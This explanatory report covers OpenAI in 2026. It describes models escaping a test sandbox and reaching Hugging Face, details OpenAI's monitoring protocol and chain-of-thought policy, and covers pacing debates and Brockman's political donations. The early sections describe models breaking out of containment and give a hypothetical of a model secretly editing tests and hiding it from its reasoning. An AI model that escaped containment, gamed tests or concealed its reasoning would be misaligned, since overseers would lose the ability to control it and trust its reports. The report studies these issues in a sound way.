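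Hugging Face did have this problem. The American model it tried first was too restricted to be useful for the job, so it turned to a Chinese one. But Shontell had asked how to stop OpenAI's models from getting out, and Brockman mostly talked about how to help the victims of attacks. Some observers wondered whether OpenAI had staged the incident to advertise its models, but Forlini found no evidence of this, and news reports suggested that OpenAI's safety teams were alarmed. She did note that OpenAI's disclosure ended with a pitch for its products and its programme for trusted defenders.

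By mid-August Brockman was more direct. He admitted in *The Defender's Window* that OpenAI had underestimated its models' real-world cyber abilities, and said it was strengthening its safety requirements as a result. He also wrote that OpenAI was using its models to look for weaknesses in its own code and infrastructure, and that models now reviewed almost all its security alerts before a person saw them.

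Stratechery's interviewer asked in September why OpenAI had not previously used its models to test the security of its own sandbox, the isolated environment that is supposed to contain a model during testing. The company had been talking since February about a coming wave of models with strong hacking skills, and had set up a programme to give defenders access to them. The interviewer said it didn't feel as though OpenAI had been particularly concerned about cybersecurity.

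Brockman replied that OpenAI did have a sandbox around the test. Early in the year, it had also assigned some of its best engineers to design a much more secure one from scratch, and they had built it. He conceded that a couple of months earlier "could have also been the time" for a big defensive push, but said the weaker models of that period would have made much less progress. He said OpenAI had since moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing the company, and that its culture had changed, with much higher standards.

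This explains why a later effort would find more, but not why the sandbox failed. The models that got out in July were evidently good enough to find its weaknesses, so OpenAI could probably have used the same models to find them first. Brockman also did not say why the test had not run in the more secure environment.

OpenAI wrote in its account of August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its strongest models and on its most advanced training runs. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

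Leike had wanted OpenAI to spend more on security and monitoring in 2024. He had named the right weaknesses two years before the incident, though this doesn't prove that more spending then would have prevented it.

### Why OpenAI leaves a model's reasoning alone

Brockman's best evidence that OpenAI puts safety ahead of performance is a decision about training. Reasoning models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other AI systems can read these steps for signs that a model is planning to cheat or deceive. Brockman told Shontell that OpenAI saw this possibility from the beginning of reasoning models.

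He said that training a model to produce reasoning that looks good can improve its results, because this teaches it not to be illogical. But the reasoning then loses its faithfulness, meaning it no longer reliably reflects how the model reaches its answer.

Suppose a model has to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests, and it writes in its reasoning that it will secretly change the tests instead. A monitor that reads the reasoning can catch this. If the developer then penalises the model for writing such sentences, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating and stop writing about it. The developer can't tell which from the reasoning, and has lost a warning sign.

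Brockman called OpenAI's rule against this kind of training "a very clear line in the sand". He said people sometimes drift towards crossing it and the company corrects them each time. If OpenAI has kept to this, it has repeatedly given up some performance to keep its models easier to oversee. That would be a more concrete answer to Leike than anything in the 2024 statement. But the evidence is mostly Brockman's word, and he said OpenAI does not broadcast these decisions much.

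The rule also helps only when someone reads the reasoning, and OpenAI had left some runs unmonitored. Since the incident, it has required monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results) and all evaluations involving tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning.

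OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting concerning activity. If the activity looks like a serious security breach, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI could see a way forward on keeping models monitorable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is less confident about how long monitoring will work. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026), he thinks monitoring is becoming less reliable and laboratories may have to slow down when they can no longer show with confidence that their systems are safe.

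### The slowdown of 2026

OpenAI kept its promises about the Preparedness Framework and release dates better than its promise about security. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at that point to give it time to work out further protections.

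On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant part of the work on Astra were still on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety.

The pause was partial, because some training and testing of Astra continued under the new security rules. It was also short, as OpenAI announced Astra's release on 3 September, less than four weeks after deciding that the model might be critical. The company told Fortune that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in its own announcement it named the incident as one of two developments behind the added urgency. The framework and the embarrassment probably both had an effect.

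So when Brockman said in September that safety, security and alignment were becoming almost the bottleneck, this had already happened to OpenAI's most advanced work. He told Stratechery that the company treats safety, security, alignment and capability "all as requirements" and wants to advance them together. He also said that OpenAI had been prepared for this moment, which is hard to reconcile with its having just paused training to strengthen its defences and extend its monitoring.

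CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that later in September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Brockman and Altman had written in 2024 that they would accept release delays until OpenAI met its safety bar. The Astra decision is the clearest case of the company doing what they said it would.

### Pacing and the doubts inside OpenAI

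Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of AI development so that safety work can keep up. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. They argued that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The statement had 1,171 signatories according to its website, and Fortune (2026) soon reported more than 1,200.

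Pachocki and Chen signed for OpenAI. Leike, who now works at Anthropic, signed too, so he and OpenAI's research leaders were asking for the same thing two years after he resigned. Brockman is not among the 20 prominent signatories at the top of the list, but he may have signed further down, and his absence from the top doesn't imply opposition. A few days earlier he had told Shontell that a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was "quite good". Hassabis wanted an oversight body for AI modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself. Brockman thought a good framework could speed companies up, because uncertainty about the rules slows everyone down.

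Pachocki went further in early September, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards, and also called for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. The same week, Brockman said OpenAI was building systems "in a way that they are controllable" and pacing itself step by step. Both men accepted that safety should limit speed, but Pachocki was much more willing to say that existing methods were not good enough.

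Some of their colleagues had voiced similar doubts in personal comments published with *Pacing the Frontier*. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment preparedness at OpenAI, expected new models every couple of weeks that would make misuse and misalignment more dangerous, and worried that efforts to reduce these risks might not keep up. Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, wanted companies to coordinate a slowdown because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". These comments come from people who chose to sign, so they don't establish how common such doubts are among OpenAI's staff. In August OpenAI acknowledged that meeting its new security standards had already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

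A company with such doubts could keep its strongest models internal. This would be a serious problem for iterative deployment, because users can't find faults in a model they never see. It also wouldn't remove the danger, since the models that reached Hugging Face did so during an internal OpenAI test.

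## Brockman's political donations and the dispute over AI regulation

While Brockman was saying in 2026 that safety should limit how fast OpenAI moves, he was one of the largest donors to Leading the Future (LTF), a political network that campaigns for light regulation of AI. He and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million in 2025. They later dropped plans for a second gift of the same size after OpenAI employees and others objected.

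### Super PACs and Leading the Future

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Much of the money goes on advertising. Election spending by corporations and very rich people has grown since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*, as the watchdog Campaign Legal Center explains in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs must disclose their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Some political nonprofits do not have to disclose theirs, as Koltai (2026) notes in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, but they can give money to super PACs.

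LTF launched in August 2025 and said it had $100 million in backing. According to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), its backers included Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity. Andreessen Horowitz also invests in OpenAI. LTF's leaders are Josh Vlasto, who has worked for senior Democrats, and Zac Moffatt, who runs a conservative consulting firm. The network passes most of its money to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic candidates and American Mission for Republicans. It also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which runs policy ads and does not have to disclose its donors.

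The founders copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, for which Vlasto is also a spokesman. In 2024 Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto sceptic, and spent $10 million against another candidate in a California primary. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as raising a very large fund and using it to punish candidates who want regulation its donors oppose and to reward allies in both parties. This can work even where the group spends nothing, because politicians who have seen a colleague lose may avoid the subject.

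LTF wants one federal policy on AI instead of separate state laws. Its leaders said at the launch that their opponents wanted to "erect a patchwork of regulation". There is a reasonable argument for a single policy, since a company offers the same model in every state and would otherwise have to satisfy many sets of rules. The danger is that Congress could block the state laws without passing strong rules of its own. The House of Representatives voted for something close to this in 2025, when it passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate removed the moratorium after opposition from both parties. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had supported the moratorium, so LTF's position at its launch was close to OpenAI's.

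### What the Brockmans pledged and what they paid

LTF said the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that only the first half arrived. The news site NOTUS reported from LTF's FEC filing that Greg and Anna Brockman had each given $12.5 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which compiles FEC data, lists the same two donations and no others from them through March 2026.

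The Brockmans' $25 million was about half of the $50.3 million LTF raised in 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, together gave the same amount that year and then doubled their total, which reduced the Brockmans' share to a third by March.

The Brockmans also gave $25 million in September 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. MAGA Inc. raised about $102 million in the second half of that year. Techyes' *OpenAI president Greg Brockman Trump super PAC* reports, citing a filing, that the gift was nearly a quarter of that total and that no donor gave more. The couple therefore gave the two groups a total of $50 million in 2025, which is easy to confuse with the $50 million that LTF had announced for itself.

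The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found no earlier political donations from Brockman and his wife anywhere near this scale, and the couple said in late December 2025 that they had only started making political contributions that year, according to Business Insider (2026).

### Brockman's reasons

Brockman has said little in public about why he chose LTF. In a 2025 post on X, he wrote that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation" and that being pro-AI means being thoughtful. *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026), a Reuters report, quotes the post. Brockman's spokesperson declined to discuss the donations for that report. In May 2026, Brockman told the Wall Street Journal that he did not agree with all of LTF's spending decisions.

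His other statements suggest that he wants some oversight, preferably national and with a large role for industry. In July, for example, he praised the oversight body that Demis Hassabis proposed. After the Hugging Face incident, he and five other technology executives signed Trump's voluntary safety agreement, which commits their companies to work with "independent auditors".

None of this contradicts LTF's call for a single national framework, but it is harder to reconcile with some of the network's actions. In May, Build American AI said it supported an Illinois AI safety bill but criticized its requirement for outside audits of the most advanced models, according to Gizmodo. The group argued that audits could become politicized or ineffective if bureaucracies without enough AI expertise ran them. One can object to how a law might work and still welcome audits in general, but Brockman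 signed a voluntary promise on auditing a few months after a group in the network he funded had opposed a mandatory version.

### The critics' case

Campaign Legal Center objects to political spending by the AI industry in general. It calculates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-aligned political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. In its view, this money can determine who can run a serious campaign and how the winners later vote, while ordinary people's concerns get less attention. It cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Its total includes money from Anthropic, which has given at least $40 million to LTF's main rival, Public First Action. Anthropic's money supports stronger safeguards, but the company also has a commercial interest in the rules, and by Campaign Legal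 Center's argument, a good cause doesn't make this kind of influence acceptable.

Other critics focus on the gap between what OpenAI says and what its president funds. LTF opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and Rozen counted at least 48 congressional races that it was trying to influence. One of its candidates, Andy Barr of Kentucky, supports a federal law to stop states from regulating AI. Two others said on their websites that they opposed "heavy-handed" regulation. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC formed to counter LTF, told Rozen that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" because they know what the public thinks. LTF's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, did not address the Brockmans' donation but replied that the group wanted members of Congress who would work for "a strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework".

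The gap was smaller when the Brockmans gave the money. OpenAI has since changed its position. By June 2026 it had endorsed SB 315, a strong Illinois safety bill, and suggested that this and similar laws in New York and California could set the standard for federal law. LTF partly followed. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after it had passed, and that LTF endorsed New York's law, the RAISE Act. The year before, the two groups had run a $10 million campaign for a federal law overriding the states. But LTF kept spending on candidates who opposed strict regulation, and most of its money went to elections.

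Many of the complaints about LTF's tactics concern concealment. After the watchdog Midas Project and the journalist Taylor Lorenz exposed several anonymous X accounts, Build American AI admitted that an outside contractor was behind them. Lorenz had also uncovered a campaign that paid influencers to spread anti-China messages. The agency running the campaign said it reported directly to Vlasto.

Sledge reported that LTF had routed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), American Mission paid one company $17.4 million and Think Big paid another $21.3 million, each for a wide range of services. Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC in May that this hides which consultants and advertisers ultimately get the money. LTF has said its methods are legal. The FEC doesn't currently have enough commissioners to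 rule on the complaint.

Viewers can seldom tell from the advertisements what the donors want. Koltai found that LTF's money had paid for one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Neither mentioned AI. Super PACs funded by Public First Action, a rival of LTF, did much the same, supporting or attacking Trump depending on the audience.

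The boycott campaign QuitGPT, which urges people to delete ChatGPT, took the protest to voters. On its website, *Bleeding the Future*, it asks politicians to pledge to refuse LTF's support and claims a coalition of more than 50 grassroots organisations. It also alleges that LTF funded a news site on which AI posed as human journalists, and that it ran a fake activist account calling for political violence. LTF's largest recorded donors are the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's two founders, and OpenAI denies funding it, so QuitGPT overstates its case when it writes that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC.

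### The campaign against Alex Bores

LTF's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act who ran in the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Sledge calculated from FEC records that LTF and Public First together spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him. That was about two-fifths of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all the year's primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June.

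This looks like the Fairshake method, but most of the money supported Bores. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts LTF's spending against him at more than $8.1 million and Public First's spending for him at about $15 million. Together these are somewhat more than Sledge's total, perhaps because the two reports counted different expenses or dates. On either count, Public First outspent LTF by roughly $5 million or more.

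Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the voters did not choose an opponent of regulation. LTF endorsed the RAISE Act even though it had spent millions against the bill's co-author. The race is therefore poor evidence that LTF's money bought a change in policy. The spending might still have warned other legislators, though that would be hard to detect from the result. Bores, by contrast, told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

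### The November results

Both networks spent much less on the general election. According to Sledge's analysis, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. LTF spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Its one large expenditure in a competitive race was the $4.8 million that two of its super PACs spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

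Stan reports that in a Fortune count of the closest races, most Republicans supported by either AI network lost. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but some of its own candidates also lost, and AI was only one of many issues. Voters gave clearer evidence of public feeling the same day, when they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In a poll commissioned by Guardrails Alliance in three Midwestern states, about three-quarters of likely voters said an AI super PAC's support would make them less likely to back a candidate.

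Wins and losses are an imperfect measure of LTF's influence. Hunt told Axios after the second quarter that the group was "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions" (*Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). Money spent on a candidate who would have won anyway doesn't change the election, but it may earn goodwill from the new member of Congress. LTF finished the election with just over $20 million left.

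### How OpenAI and Brockman backed away

By spring 2026, OpenAI employees were raising concerns about LTF with the company's global affairs team. One employee told Transformer that at a tense meeting in May, staff pressed Chris Lehane, the team's head, to explain OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC. On 28 May, Brockman publicly denied that OpenAI was funding LTF and said the money came from him and his wife.

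In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June, OpenAI wrote that it had not donated to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and that the Brockmans supported LTF personally. It said it did not direct LTF's activities or have "visibility into their operations". It also said that it supported thoughtful regulation and rigorous testing of powerful AI, and that groups should not use tactics that disguise who is behind a campaign.

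Some employees welcomed the statement, including Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, who said he disliked much of what he had heard about LTF. Outside critics were less satisfied. The Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of lying about its part in creating LTF.

Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack he felt "terrible" that LTF kept reflecting on OpenAI and had become such a distraction for people there. He wrote that he and Anna had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He did not announce this publicly.

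In July, seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, according to Fearn (*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, 2026). On 11 September, Euronews reported that the company now wanted legally binding regulation (*OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules*, 2026).

The New York Times revealed the Slack message and the missing donation on 30 September. Two days later, in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) used a set of Slack messages to describe the politics inside OpenAI. Guardrails Alliance also said that pressure from inside and outside the company had changed Brockman's mind. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

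Brockman's message supports the view that employees influenced him, but the second $25 million was already late by the May meeting, so he may have had doubts earlier or other reasons to wait. LTF had told the Times in February that the money would arrive in the first quarter of 2026. His message was also about harm to the company, and in the part the Times published, he did not say that LTF was wrong about regulation.

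### Whether a president's giving can be separate from his company

OpenAI's claim of separation is correct as a matter of accounting. FEC records list the money under the Brockmans' own names, and nobody has produced evidence of a payment from OpenAI. The company's policies also moved away from those of LTF's other main funders. Employees gave to Guardrails Alliance, and no one treats their donations as OpenAI's policy. If executives could not give privately, those employees' donations would be hard to defend too.

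The organisational separation between OpenAI and LTF is less clear. Lehane advised on setting up LTF and its affiliates while he ran OpenAI's global affairs. People in AI policy circles believe he picked Vlasto as one of LTF's leaders, and neither OpenAI nor LTF denied this when Transformer asked. OpenAI said Lehane was consulted at the start and has no current involvement, but its June statement did not mention the consultation.

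Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders. He later said the "corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with LTF's two leaders rather than with him. LTF replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Vlasto and Moffatt alone made the decisions. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" to mean Brockman. If so, he thought of Brockman's donation as the company's, and politicians who receive the network's help could easily do the same.

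An OpenAI spokesperson also said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. This may be true of direct gifts, but NOTUS reported that LTF gave the nonprofit $5 million in 2025, when the Brockmans supplied half of LTF's money.

Brockman and Anna gave more than a hundred times as much to LTF as the seven employees gave to Guardrails Alliance. His position also makes his giving different from theirs. He helps set OpenAI's direction, speaks for it in public and owns a large stake in it, whose value depends partly on how governments regulate AI. His donations are his own choice, but he acknowledged in his message to staff that he can't stop other people from connecting them with OpenAI.
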